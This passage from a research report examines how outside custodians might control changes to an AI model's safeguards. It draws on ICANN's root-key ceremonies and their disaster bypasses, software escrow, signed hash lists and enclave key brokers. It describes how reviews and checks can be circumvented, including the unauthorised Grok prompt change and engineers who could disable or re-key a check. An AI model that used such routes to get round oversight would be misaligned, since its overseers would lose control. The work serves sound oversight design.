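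The claim that the volunteers could refuse to take part is harder to dismiss. A ceremony needs three of a site's seven officers, so five can block it by refusing. ICANN could then use the other site, which has its own officers and everything needed for signing. Blocking ordinary ceremonies at both sites would therefore take ten of the fourteen officers, five on each coast.

Even then, ICANN's staff could continue. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) sets out what they should do if Crypto Officers are unavailable and the existing signatures are about to expire. Staff first tell the officers that a ceremony is necessary, and pick another date if there is time. If circumstances allow, officers may send in their keys by courier. Otherwise, staff film the event, prepare written attestations and drill open the deposit boxes. They can then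 use the cards inside to sign the request and send the result to Verisign.

The HSM cannot identify the person inserting a card. Its signatures come from the same root key whoever that person is, so resolvers everywhere would accept them without warning their users.

If neither facility is accessible, staff may instead create a temporary root key in an HSM elsewhere. They may also create one if all the HSMs have failed and the Recovery Key Share Holders are unavailable. Creating a temporary key is much less convenient than drilling, because resolvers would not already be configured to trust it.

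The operator can depart from normal controls in a disaster without a volunteer's consent. The practice statement requires the operator's management to approve, document and communicate any such departure. A committee of ICANN and PTI representatives maintains the practice statement and can amend it, also without a volunteer's consent. An American court could also direct an order at ICANN's staff without involving the volunteers.

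The procedure has no separate rule for officers who can attend but refuse. It applies when ICANN cannot complete a standard ceremony in time because of unforeseen events beyond its control. A mass refusal would probably fit that description, though the officers might argue that a strike over something ICANN did was neither unforeseen nor beyond its control. The drilling can start without a ruling from an outside body on this question.

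The bypass is justified because root signatures expire. If a boycott succeeded, validating resolvers would begin to reject answers from the root within weeks, and people who depended on them would lose access to much of the internet. Few people would want any ten volunteers to have that power. A gate around an AI model's safeguards has less need of a bypass, except for urgent repairs, because refusing a change normally leaves the old safeguards in force.

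The volunteers make it very likely that an irregular use of the key would be detected. Staff who secretly opened three boxes would have to replace the locks or the boxes, reproduce numbered bags, and explain the video recordings and access logs. At the next ceremony, an officer might find that a key no longer fits or that a bag has the wrong number. The key management policy also emphasises detection, describing "undetected" theft, tampering or unauthorised use of the key as completely unacceptable.

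Drilling the boxes in secret would also require several employees to cooperate, because the staff roles remain separate. That is a real obstacle to one dishonest engineer, but a weaker one to ICANN's management, to which all the employees answer. Copying the ceremonies would usefully make it hard for an AI developer to change safeguards in secret, but it would not give outsiders a binding veto. They would have one only if they kept the cards as well as the keys to the boxes, and if the developer could not replace the key that the check accepts.

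### A broken safe and a pandemic

Two incidents tested the arrangement in 2020. The first came in February, when a safe in El Segundo failed to open shortly before ceremony 40. ICANN postponed the ceremony by a few days while locksmiths dealt with it. The key would have been out of reach even if all the necessary volunteers had been in the room.

The pandemic then kept the volunteers at home. For the April ceremony, several Crypto Officers sent their deposit-box keys to ICANN and followed remotely as staff opened the boxes. The ceremony produced signatures for nine months instead of the usual three, so that nobody would need to travel again that year. *Root KSK Rollover 2026* (Arends, 2026) includes a timeline in which the volunteers could not travel in 2020 and 2021 and in-person ceremonies resumed in 2022. *The 2024-2026 Root Zone KSK Rollover* (Wessels and Arends) reports that the disruption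 also delayed the replacement of the root key.

ICANN added a scenario for an extended signing period to its disaster procedure on 7 April 2020, shortly before that month's ceremony, according to the procedure's change log. Under the current version, ICANN's and PTI's executives approve a plan for extra signatures, and staff store them securely and release them to Verisign as needed. Normally, no signature may expire more than 180 days ahead. ICANN keeps the extra signatures until their expiry dates fall within that limit.

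The April ceremony differed from drilling open the safe deposit boxes because the officers who posted their keys had agreed to do so. But they had to rely on couriers to deliver the keys and on a video link to see what the staff were doing. With signatures stockpiled, a volunteer who fell out with ICANN that summer would also have had nothing to withhold until the following year. Custodians of AI safeguards who signed several changes in advance would give up their leverage in the same way.

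### What resolvers must do before a new key works

A new root key is useless until resolvers trust it, so resolver operators have a kind of power that the volunteers lack. Many resolvers add new keys automatically. ICANN publishes the new key in the root's list of keys, which the current key signs, and a resolver that finds the new key there continuously for 30 days adds it to its trust anchors. ICANN described this waiting period to network administrators in July 2026. The wait gives the rightful operator time to notice and react if a thief uses a stolen root key to introduce another one. Other resolvers get new keys through software updates or from administrators who install them by hand.

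IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) applies when the root key is lost or compromised, for example because someone has broken its algorithm. ICANN must be able to publish an interim key within 48 hours. It then gives resolver operators at least 30 days' notice before relying on the new key alone.

If the old key were lost, staff would discover the loss at the next ceremony at the latest, when Verisign should still have at least 33 days of signatures. Publishing an interim key would take two days and the notice period another 30, leaving at least one day to spare. The automatic method would not work, because it needs the old key to sign the list that introduces the new one. Operators would have to install the new key by hand, and any resolver that missed the change would become "inoperable", in the plan's word.

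The same problem arises if staff make a temporary key while the old one is locked in a facility they can't enter. Drilling the boxes lets staff produce signatures that resolvers already accept, whereas a temporary key needs the cooperation of many people outside ICANN. Those people could refuse a suspicious new key, but they could object to misuse of the existing one only by no longer trusting the root key at all.

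### The key change of 11 October 2026

APNIC's *Rolling the root key* (2026) points out that ICANN had replaced the root key only once before, on 11 October 2018, although its stated aim was to use each key for about five years. The second change took longer than planned. ICANN generated a new key in April 2023, abandoned it, and generated another on 26 April 2024. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* calls the current key KSK-2024 and the key it replaced KSK-2017. KSK-2024 entered the root's list on 11 January 2025, so resolvers that use the automatic method should have begun to trust it on 10 February 2025. It remained on standby for another 20 months.

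Under the practice statement's schedule, in a quarter when the keys switch, the old key signs the first ten-day slot and the new key signs the rest. The fourth quarter began on 1 October, so the new key took over on the 11th. ICANN would have needed both keys' signatures from the August ceremony. By October, the volunteers had nothing left to approve, although Verisign and ICANN could still have postponed the switch.

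In July, ICANN had reported that over 95% of the resolvers that send information about their trust anchors were ready, a figure that could not cover resolvers that send none. The Japanese domain registry JPRS, in *ICANNが新KSKへの切り替え完了と、今後の予定を発表* (2026), reported that ICANN announced on 15 October that the change had gone as planned and that it was assessing reports of some affected systems. A German trade newsletter, Domain Brief, in *Der Schlüsselwechsel der Root-Zone ist ohne größere bekannte Störungen angelaufen*, found no major public reports of disruption in the first days. It did find an administrator who said that mail had stopped moving on servers with Ubuntu 22.04 or older because they could no longer look up signed domains.

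The best-documented failure involved an ASUS home router. *ASUS missed the key* (Niiranen, 2026) reports that the model's latest official software, dated 31 August 2026, contained only the old key. When Niiranen tested the router on 12 October, Reddit's main address worked, but two addresses that supply its images and two unrelated websites did not. Google's and Cloudflare's resolvers found all of them, and the failed lookups worked when Niiranen bypassed the router's signature validation for them. Some other sites still loaded, partly because resolvers keep recent answers for a while, so the fault looked like intermittent trouble with individual websites. A third-party version of the ASUS software had included the new key since February.

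In this case, a security check rejected genuine answers because its manufacturer had not updated its list of keys. A check on an AI model's safeguards could fail in the same way after the custodians change their keys.

Resolvers that know both root keys can still accept either. ICANN plans to revoke KSK-2017 on 11 January 2027 and remove it from the list on 22 March. It intends to change the key about every three years, with each successor spending about two years on standby. A ready successor would make an emergency change much quicker, but there will be none from the January revocation until resolvers have learned the next key.

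That next key may also need a new design. KSK-2024 is a 2,048-bit RSA key. Domain Brief reported in October that ICANN planned to generate an elliptic-curve key in 2027 and retire the RSA key in 2029. The NSA's December advisory and the suspected weakness in some elliptic curves now put that choice in doubt.

### The design that would have shared the key itself

Before the root was signed, the US government considered an arrangement that would have given outsiders much more power. *Proposed Process Flow No. 6*, a diagram from its 2008 consultation, divides the job of root key operator among two or more organisations. It shows six numbered operators, with room for others. Together they would generate the root key and sign the root's list of keys. Each would hold a fragment of the root key, and all of them, or some agreed number, would have to combine their fragments to reconstruct it. An administrator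 would still authorise changes to the root zone and updates to the keys.

The government instead chose an arrangement in which ICANN managed the root key on behalf of the US Department of Commerce, as the DNSSEC Deployment Initiative noted in *Root zone KSK practice statement issued* (2010). Verisign later moved from its agreement with the government to a contract with ICANN.

If separate organisations had held fragments of the root key, ICANN would have had no deposit boxes to drill. A group of holders large enough to block reconstruction could have withheld the key indefinitely, and the only way around them would have been a new key that resolvers around the world had to accept. This arrangement would also have increased the risk of an outage, since too few organisations might have cooperated before the signatures expired. Each reconstruction would also have exposed the key, which threshold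 signatures avoid.

An AI developer that wanted to give outsiders a real veto would do better to start from the 2008 diagram than from the ceremonies. The custodians would keep their own keys on their own premises, and the developer would hold no copy. ICANN's scripts, recordings and published logs would still help people who were not in the room check what happened.

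## Source-code escrow and its release conditions

Businesses were depositing software with outsiders decades before ICANN recruited its volunteers. The *Product Profile* of Iron Mountain, an American storage firm, credits the company with creating the technology escrow industry in 1982. Customers typically license a program in executable form, which a computer can run but programmers cannot easily alter. Repairs and upgrades require the source code, which suppliers guard as a trade secret, so if the supplier closes, nobody can maintain the program. The supplier (the depositor) therefore leaves a copy of the source code with an escrow agent, who releases it to the customer (the beneficiary) if the supplier fails in one of the agreed ways.

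### From deposit to release

The Louisiana Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget (2018) published Iron Mountain's standard three-party agreement among the papers for a contract under review. The contract covered software for the state police's video gaming division, and the supplier, IGT Global Solutions, was the depositor.

The supplier makes the first deposit and fills in a form describing it. If any of the material is encrypted, the supplier must deposit the decryption keys too. Iron Mountain then compares the delivery with the form by eye. According to Iron Mountain's *Escrow verification services FAQ*, if the form lists three CDs labelled A, B and C, staff count the discs and check the labels.

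The software licence, not the escrow agreement, determines when the supplier must deposit new versions. Iron Mountain has no duty to chase a late update or warn the customer about it. For $450 a year, it will remind the supplier about updates at least every six months and tell the customer about the last deposit.

Anyone who wants to know whether the deposit works has to order a test:

| Test | What Iron Mountain does | List price |
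|---|---|---|
| File list | Checks that the files are readable, lists them and scans for viruses | $2,750 |
| Level 1 | Looks for build instructions and lists everything needed to recreate the supplier's systems | $5,250 or more |
| Level 2 | Compiles the source code into a program | By quotation |
| Level 3 | Compares that program, bit by bit, with the one the customer is running | By quotation |
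| Level 4 | Installs the program and runs agreed tests on it | By quotation |

The customer can demand the deposit in four cases: the supplier breaches the licence so badly that the customer must take over the supplier's work, the supplier stops operating as a going concern, a receiver or similar official is appointed for it, or it goes bankrupt. A receivership or an involuntary bankruptcy counts only if it lasts more than 60 days.

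The customer sends Iron Mountain a request, and Iron Mountain notifies the supplier within five business days. The supplier then has 20 business days to send "contrary instructions", a signed statement on company letterhead that the event "has not occurred or has been cured". The supplier need not attach evidence, and Iron Mountain need not investigate whether the statement is true.

If the supplier objects, Iron Mountain keeps the deposit until the two sides agree, the supplier withdraws its objection, or an arbitrator or court decides. Each side appoints an arbitrator, and those two choose a single arbitrator to settle the case. Written arguments are limited to ten pages and the hearing in Boston to two days, but the agreement sets no deadline for a decision. Iron Mountain may also file an interpleader action, which asks a court to decide between the rival claims.

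If the supplier does not object in time, Iron Mountain may release the deposit once it has received any undisputed fees. The customer must keep the material confidential and may use it only to continue receiving the benefits of the original licence. The escrow agreement ends when the deposit is released.

Other agents use much the same procedure, as SourceFile's *SourceFlex Software Escrow Agreement* (2000) and Escrow London's *Single Beneficiary SaaS Escrow Agreement Template* (2020) show:

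| | SourceFile | Iron Mountain | Escrow London |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governing law | California | Massachusetts | England |
| Customer's demand | Written notice | Written request | Statutory or notarised declaration |
| Time to object | 30 days | 20 business days | 10 business days |
| Arbitration | Optional clause | Hearing of up to two days | On documents alone |

All three treat the supplier's silence as consent. This suits the problem escrow was designed for, because a supplier that has closed may have nobody left to object, and the customer can have the code in about five weeks. But a supplier still in business can stop the automatic release with one letter. SourceFile's agreement does cover such a supplier, because its triggers include events that demonstrate the supplier's "unwillingness" to meet its obligations. The supplier can still deny being unwilling, and the customer must then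 prove it.

### Why a supplier's bankruptcy does not cancel the licence

Released source code would be of little value if the supplier's bankruptcy ended the customer's right to use it. In the United States, a bankruptcy trustee or a company reorganising in bankruptcy may, with the court's approval, reject a contract under which both sides still have duties. The other side can claim damages but usually receives only the same fraction of its claim as other unsecured creditors.

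The House Judiciary Committee's *Bankruptcy and Intellectual Property Amendments* (1988) describes how a bankrupt company could reject a licence it had granted. Richmond Metal Finishers licensed a metal-coating process to Lubrizol and filed for bankruptcy a year later. It then rejected the licence because it expected to earn more from the technology elsewhere. In 1985, the US Court of Appeals for the Fourth Circuit allowed the rejection and held that it could not consider the harm to Lubrizol. Some other American courts did weigh such harm. In 1983, a bankruptcy court in Washington State refused to approve a rejection that would have put the licensee out of business.

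*Public Law 100-506* (1988) added section 365(n) to the U.S. Bankruptcy Code. If a bankrupt supplier's trustee rejects a licence of intellectual property, the licensee can either treat the contract as ended and claim damages, or keep its rights for the rest of the term and any extension it is entitled to. A licensee that keeps its rights must continue paying royalties and cannot deduct what the supplier owes it. The trustee must not interfere with the licensee's rights under the licence or "any agreement supplementary" to it, including a right to obtain the technology "from another entity".

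An escrow agent fits that description, although section 365(n) does not mention escrow. The law firm Cooley takes the view in *Protecting IP Rights From A Licensor's Bankruptcy* (2009) that supplementary agreements should include source-code escrow. Iron Mountain's and SourceFile's agreements support this reading by stating that the escrow is supplementary to the licence. These are the opinions of lawyers and contracting parties rather than a court's ruling.

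Section 365(n) has limits even for a licensee. According to the House committee, rejection ends any duty to supply updates or training, so the licensee is left with the technology as it stands. An organisation that held a copy of an AI model only to watch over its safeguards would need a licence to use the section. The section does not apply when a solvent developer breaks its promises.

### How many deposits are usable

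Most published figures on deposit quality come from Iron Mountain, which sold the tests. Its *Results of CIO Survey Demonstrate Importance of Technology Escrow Verification* (2009) reported that 66% of deposits were incomplete and 92% needed additional input from programmers. The company's undated FAQ puts the first figure at over 76%, repeats the second, and adds that 38% of verified deposits had no configuration or build instructions. Its product profile cites unnamed studies for a range of 80–90%.

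These figures probably reflect a real problem, but they are a poor measure of its size. The FAQ's 76% covers only deposits sent in for analysis. In Iron Mountain's *The case for technology escrow*, John Boruvka, a manager at the company, said it verified about half of its deposits. Customers who paid for tests may have had more reason to worry than others. "Incomplete" could also mean anything from a missing third-party tool to missing source code. The 92% figure is the most troubling for customers, because the programmers whose help they need may have left by the time the code is released.

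The British company NCC Group bought Iron Mountain's escrow business for £156 million in 2021, according to Escode's *Iron Mountain Software Escrow Acquisition*. Escode, the NCC division that now runs the business, also sells verification, which tests the deposit. Under Escrow London's template, the parties agree that verification "does not warrant the usability" of the deposit. *Investing in business continuity*, published by the Society for Computers and Law, partly blames inadequate arrangements on customers who treat an escrow agreement as a rigid set of standard terms.

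### ICANN's compulsory escrow

ICANN requires escrow from registries, which run top-level domains, and registrars, which sell domain names to the public. Both must deposit their records of who holds which name. ICANNWiki's *Data Escrow* traces ICANN's stricter enforcement to the collapse of the registrar RegisterFly. Thousands of RegisterFly's customers lost their names or waited months before another registrar, GoDaddy, took over the names.

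ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Program* lets registrars use DENIC, a German agent, for free or pay one of four other approved agents, three in China and one in Russia. The latest technical rules have been compulsory since 21 August 2025. ICANN's *Base Registry Agreement* (2026) requires registries to start following its escrow procedures within 14 days of their domain being added to the DNS root.

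DENIC's *Registry Data Escrow Agreement* (2017) differs from the commercial agreements mainly in giving the depositor little discretion. The registry sends a full copy of its data every Sunday and at least the changes on each of the other six days. It encrypts each deposit with the agent's public key and signs it with its own private key. Within 24 hours, the agent checks the signature, decrypts the files, validates their format and reports the result to both the registry and ICANN. The agent must also report any deposit that doesn't arrive.

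A failed deposit can lead to a release. If a Sunday deposit is missing or fails the checks, ICANN notifies the registry and the agent. If ICANN does not receive confirmation of a valid deposit within seven days, it can demand everything the agent holds. It can also demand this if the registry becomes insolvent or its contract with ICANN ends. The agent must make the data available within 24 hours of ICANN's written notice, which is too short to allow a month for contrary instructions.

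Although ICANN is not the registry's customer, the escrow agreement names it as a third-party beneficiary. This lets it enforce the terms on behalf of domain holders, who have no contract with the agent. If a registry's essential services fail for too long, ICANN can appoint an emergency operator. Those services include making escrow deposits. In 2017, ICANN appointed Nominet, which runs the .uk domain, to take over .WED after the domain's public look-up service failed. Nominet later took over .DESI, the second domain in the emergency operator programme.

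ICANN can impose these terms because a registry cannot operate a domain in the root without its contract. An AI developer needs no comparable permission from an escrow beneficiary, so a government would have to require escrow by law or as a condition of buying the developer's services. Registration data are also much easier to check than an AI model. A program can confirm that a list of domain names is in the right format, but no such test can establish that a model still refuses everything it should.

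### Why a deposit cannot stop a safeguard change

An escrow agent holds one copy of the deposited material, and the developer keeps another to run the service. Under Escrow London's template, the depositor also remains the sole owner of the material. The developer can therefore retrain the working copy, rewrite the system prompt or switch off a filter without needing anything from the agent. The deposit stays unchanged and has no effect on the model people are using.

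The duty to deposit updates may even help a developer hide that it has weakened a safeguard. The developer can deposit the weakened version as a routine update, and an agent that checks only the label will accept it. If the agreement lets the agent discard older versions, the evidence of the original safeguard may disappear. DENIC, for example, may destroy registry deposits after a year.

Only a gate could prevent the change. Escrow can at best help to detect it or impose a cost on the developer afterwards.

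### The AI escrow now on sale

Several agents already offer escrow for AI systems. Escode's *What is software escrow* lists model weights, training schemas and hyperparameters (the settings used in training) among the contents of an AI deposit. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow* adds version histories, training data and credentials. In ITWeb's *Is escrow necessary or relevant to AI?*, the South African agent EscrowSure argues that AI customers may need prompts, datasets and vendor support as well as code.

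These companies sell protection against the loss of a service. Codekeeper's *AI escrow* uses the example of Builder.ai, once valued at $1.5 billion, which entered insolvency in 2025 and left customers to work out how to keep their apps running. Codekeeper offers to keep the necessary computers and services running for an agreed period after a release, while the customer's engineers rebuild the system on the same model or another. A developer that removed a safeguard but kept its service running would not have caused such a loss.

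Poor deposits are still a problem. Codekeeper's *What the Fable 5 shutdown teaches every business that runs on AI* concedes that if a deposit is months old or lacks half its components, the customer has a legal right to materials it cannot use.

### A reference version for comparison

An escrow agent could hold the version of a model that passed its safety tests, together with its system prompt, filters and access rules. With only a stored hash, a tester could detect that a file had changed, but not whether the change mattered. With a full copy, the tester could send the same forbidden requests to the old version and the live service. Suppose the old version answered 20 of 1,000 requests and the live service answered 100. That gap would be very unlikely to arise by chance, and the developer would have to explain it.

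The tester would need to use ordinary accounts, because a developer that recognised the test could send those requests to the old version. This method also does not work for non-public versions, such as the private copy without guardrails that Forethought fears an executive might demand. Inspectors could test those only if the agreement gave them access to the developer's internal systems.

Standard escrow terms would make such promises hard to enforce. The Iron Mountain agreement gives rights only to the parties, so a regulator or a safety organisation could not sue under it unless the parties agreed otherwise. The supplier and the customer can jointly withdraw the deposit, and a customer that wanted weaker safeguards might agree to that. After the first year, Iron Mountain can end the agreement on 60 days' notice, and if the parties do not name a successor in time, it returns or erases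 the material. An AI agreement could avoid these problems by naming an independent beneficiary, as ICANN's does, and requiring its consent to any withdrawal.

Storing the weights would give thieves another place to steal them from, and testers would have to decrypt them on powerful computers. A safer deposit would contain the hash, the other safeguards and the old version's recorded answers to a secret set of requests. Testers could then compare the live service's answers with the recorded ones without the weights. But they could not try new requests on the old version, and they would have to replace the set if the developer learned what was in it.

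### Evidence that the developer cannot rewrite

Escrow could also preserve test results, records of who approved each safeguard change, and the exact text of past system prompts. If a dispute arose years later, the developer could not quietly substitute a more favourable record, because the escrow agent would hold the original and a record of when it was deposited.

This use requires little of the agent, which does not have to hold weights. Its main weakness is that the developer chooses what to deposit. Agents do not vouch for the truth of what they store, so a test report can be false even if it has been in escrow for years. If evaluators sent their results directly to the agent, the developer could not withhold or alter them first. Daily deposits on ICANN's model would also make gaps visible, especially if the agent had to report missing records to someone outside the company.

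An agreement could release this material to a named regulator or court when someone alleges a breach. The developer could still object, but delay would do less damage than in a dispute over a running service, because the records would not change while the parties argued. Logs of users' conversations would need more care because they contain personal information, and a subpoena might force their disclosure for an unrelated purpose.

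### Release as a penalty for removing safeguards

A stronger agreement could make the removal of safeguards a release condition, in the hope of deterring the developer from removing them. The parties would have to define which changes count. The phrase "removing safeguards" might cover repairs to an overcautious filter, while a list of protected features would miss new ways of weakening the safeguards. A measurable condition, such as a specified increase in the number of forbidden requests the model answers, would be easier to prove but would cover only what the test measures.

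Under the usual procedure, a solvent developer could object and keep running the altered model during the arbitration. Giving an independent body ICANN's power to trigger release by written notice would shorten the delay. But a mistaken notice could then harm the developer, who would have little hope of compensation from the agent. Iron Mountain's agreement normally limits liability to one year's fees, about $2,000 for a basic account at its list prices, unless someone proves gross negligence or wilful misconduct.

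A government that wanted the safeguards removed could also make the release illegal. The form that the Louisiana Joint Legislative Committee on the Budget published excuses Iron Mountain from any duty that a new law makes unlawful. A customer who requests material subject to US export controls must also certify that the release would comply with them.

Publishing the weights would be the harshest penalty but also the least sensible. Anyone who obtained them could retrain the model to remove its remaining refusals, and nobody could recall the copies. The public would face many unprotected versions instead of one, and the developer could go on using its own. A developer might reasonably doubt that any responsible agent would carry out the threat.

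Releasing the weights only to a public safety institute would limit the harm. Several custodians could also share the decryption key, as ICANN's share holders do for the root key's backups, but once the institute had decrypted the weights, their security would depend on the institute alone. A release clause that covered only the test records and the text of the old safeguards would avoid that risk, and releasing those could still embarrass the developer or support a lawsuit.

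## Making an AI system reject unsigned changes to its safeguards

Escrow does not stop the developer from changing the working copy of its model. To prevent changes that the custodians have not approved, the developer's system would need a check that blocks anything from running unless enough custodians have signed it. Hashes and signatures are enough to build this check, but it protects little if the developer can switch it off.

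### The signed list

Custodians who signed only a model's weights would leave much of what determines its behaviour unsigned. RUSI (2026), a British defence think tank, distinguishes a model from the system built around it, which includes safety filters and the setting in which people use it. Two systems can therefore carry different risks even if they use the same model.

The custodians therefore need to sign a list of hashes that covers the whole system:

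| Component | What its hash covers |
|---|---|
| Weights | Every file of the model, including add-on files that adjust its behaviour |
| System prompt | The exact text, with marked gaps for details such as the date |
| Filters | The filter models and the scores at which they block a request |
| Access rules | Which customers may use which version, and who may switch filters off |
| Serving program | The code that loads the other components and applies them |

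The serving program is on the list because an altered program could load the approved filters and ignore their results. Each list has a version number. Custodians sign the hash of the list, so one signature covers every component, and changing even a comma in the system prompt invalidates it.

Ordinary software already works partly this way. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that proprietary operating systems now normally have reproducible builds, with a hash for each component. But with an AI model, outsiders cannot confirm that the system they are using is the one an inspector tested.

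Suppose a filter scores each question for danger from 0 to 1 and blocks anything above 0.5. Doctors complain that it blocks routine questions about drug doses, so the developer wants to raise the limit to 0.7. Under a 7 of 9 rule, the change would go through these steps:

1. The developer prepares the new filter settings, computes their hash and puts it in a new list. The other hashes stay the same.
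2. It sends the nine custodians the list, the new settings, its reasons and its test results.
3. The custodians recompute the hash to make sure that they are reviewing the right file. They test the old and new settings on both medical questions and forbidden requests.
4. Each custodian who agrees signs the list with a private key kept in their own HSM.
5. The developer submits the list and signatures to the check, which counts the valid signatures and compares the hash of every component with the list.
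6. If at least seven custodians have signed and every hash matches, the new settings go into service. Otherwise, the old settings stay in force.

The system has to check signatures whenever a component is loaded or changed, because someone could replace a prompt or a filter setting while the service is running. The developer also needs rules for approvals that expire and for custodians who cannot agree.

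Custodians can read a new prompt or filter setting, but they cannot read billions of weights, so they have to rely on tests for a retrained model. The model might pass every test and still behave badly on a request that nobody tried. The signatures show that seven custodians approved a particular file, which may still be unsafe.

### The change to Grok's prompt

On 14 May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa when answering unrelated questions on the social network X. One user had asked about a baseball player's salary, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. The replies stopped within a few hours, but xAI ignored reporters' questions for more than a day.

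xAI said in a statement printed by VentureBeat that someone had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt on X at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The change had circumvented xAI's review process for prompt changes, according to the statement. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reported that xAI had since reversed it. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that xAI had also blamed an unauthorised change in February, when Grok briefly censored some sources.

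With a signed list, the altered prompt would not have matched the approved hash, and the check would have kept the old prompt in use. The person could have submitted a new list containing the altered prompt's hash, but that list would have needed seven signatures. Custodians reviewing the change could have spotted the problem by reading it, since a system prompt is ordinary text.

The change did not obviously affect what Grok would refuse, so it may not have been a change to a safeguard. Checking the prompt's hash would still have detected it, because any alteration to the prompt changes the hash. But custodians would also have to approve harmless edits, such as a new greeting.

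xAI began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. It also promised a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and additional measures to ensure that employees could not change the prompt without review. Monitors can react only after a bad answer has appeared. Publishing prompts is a form of witnessing, and it helps only if the published prompt is the one in use. A compulsory review would be a gate, but one that xAI controlled.

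The company did not explain how the person got around the review. If they edited the live prompt directly, a check on its hash would have stopped them. But if they had administrator rights over the deployment software, they might have been able to turn off the check too.

### A check in the developer's own software

The check is easiest to add to the software that the developer already uses to deploy new versions. That software would hold the custodians' nine public keys and need no special hardware. Verifying seven signatures takes a fraction of a second, and hashing a 500-gigabyte model at two gigabytes a second takes about four minutes.

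Security specialists already recommend similar controls within AI companies. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to protect models against the most capable states. Computers with direct access to the weights would run only signed code that had passed testing, and staff could not write and run code on them interactively. Sensitive operations on the weights would need two authorised people, at least one of them a "custodian". The draft defines a custodian as someone with the organisation's highest internal clearance, who may well be an employee.

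In 2023, Anthropic's *Frontier Model Security* recommended "two-party control" for every system involved in developing, training, hosting and deploying the most advanced models. Nobody would have permanent access to critical systems. Anyone who needed access would have to ask a coworker, give a business reason and receive it for a limited time. The company compared this to a vault that two people open with two keys, and said it was putting the practice in place.

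Two-party control, enforced by software, could have stopped the Grok change if one employee acted alone. It protects less well against an executive who can give orders to both approvers or dismiss them.

As of early December 2026, no AI developer appears to have announced that it has given outsiders a key of this kind. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that AI companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX have also set dates in January for control standards and board reviews. Without a key, the auditors could observe changes to safeguards but not block them.

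Even if outsiders held all nine keys, the developer's engineers would still maintain the software that contains the check. They could delete the check, replace the custodians' public keys with their own, or run the model on servers without it. Users might not notice. Such a check can stop a rogue employee but cannot bind the company's management.

### An enclave that receives the key only for approved code

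Encrypting the weights makes the check harder to bypass, because the encrypted weights are useless without a key that the developer does not hold. The method relies on a secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, which is a protected part of a processor that isolates code and data from the machine's owner and from the rest of the machine, including its operating system.

When an enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the code inside it and signs the hash with a key built in by the manufacturer. The result, called an attestation, lets someone elsewhere confirm what code the enclave contains before sending it a secret. Custodians could use attestation as follows:

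1. The developer stores the weights only in encrypted form, and the custodians control the decryption key.
2. An enclave on the developer's server loads the serving program, system prompt, filters and access rules. It sends an attestation covering them to a key broker, a service that holds the decryption key for the custodians.
3. The broker compares the hashes with the latest list signed by seven custodians.
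4. If everything matches, the broker sends the decryption key in a form that only that enclave can read. If not, it sends nothing, and the weights stay unreadable.

Removing a filter from the serving program would change the program's hash, so the altered program would never receive the key. The approved program must also be unable to export the decrypted weights, or the developer could use it to copy them.

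A large service starts and restarts machines constantly, so the broker has to be automatic, and custodians approve each list once rather than every start. Who runs the broker matters as much as who signs, because a dishonest broker could release the key without any signatures. To reduce that risk, each custodian could run a broker with one share of the decryption key. Custodians who withdrew their approval could stop machines from starting, but an enclave that already had the key could keep running until it restarted.

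*CryptoTensors* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a file format with many of the necessary parts. The format encrypts each block of weights with its own key, then encrypts those keys with a master key. The file's header stays readable, so existing software can still read the file's layout. The header also contains the conditions for releasing the master key, and a signature protects them from alteration. A key broker verifies the signature and checks that the conditions are met before it sends the key. Zhu and colleagues tested a proof of concept with two widely used programs for running models.

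The format is meant to protect a model's owner from people who obtain the file, but custody of safeguards requires keeping the key from the developer itself. The format lets the program that loads the model check some conditions locally. A developer could alter that program, so the custodians would have to rely on the conditions that the broker checks. They would also need an enclave, because if the broker sent the key to an ordinary program, the developer could save the decrypted weights.

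Other projects also aim to protect the model's owner. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risks, worked with Mithril Security on a proof of concept for leasing a valuable model to an untrusted customer. In September 2026, the company OPAQUE published the Weight Custody Manifest, an open standard that locks weights to approved hardware. Pogorelec (2026) notes in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence rather than evidence from real chips.

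### The trial with GPT-2

OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tested joint control of an enclave with Anthropic and the UK government's AI Safety Institute (since renamed the AI Security Institute). *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes the trial, which aimed to let the institute test a company's model without seeing its weights or showing the company the test questions.

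Anthropic supplied the model, and the institute supplied biology questions and the code to ask them. Anthropic could read the code but not the questions. Both sides had to approve the code before it ran, and the enclave produced certificates proving that it had run only that code. Once the model and the questions were in the enclave, the evaluation took less than two hours.

The model was GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, and the questions came from CAMEL Biology, a public dataset, so neither was secret. Beers and Toner argue that researchers have already addressed the fundamental problems, but accept that the largest models would require significant engineering work.

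The trial used a 2 of 2 rule, so either party could block the evaluation by refusing. This is evidence that a company and a government body can share control over what an enclave runs. But the arrangement covered only one evaluation of one model and did not restrict what Anthropic did with its models elsewhere. A similar control on changes to safeguards would have to cover every machine that serves the public, for as long as the service lasts.

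Large AI systems are harder to protect because they run on several chips at once. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) cites a 2025 report that the protected mode on AI chips did not yet support work spread over several chips, although Nvidia had indicated that a future generation would. Newer products may have narrowed this gap. Thiergart and colleagues warn that the security claims for commercial AI chips do not cover physical attacks, which matters when the developer keeps the machines in its own building.

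*The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) is more optimistic. It argues that existing hardware can protect weights without special governance chips, but concedes that most hardware does not yet support a full set of controls built into the chip.

### A check built into the accelerator

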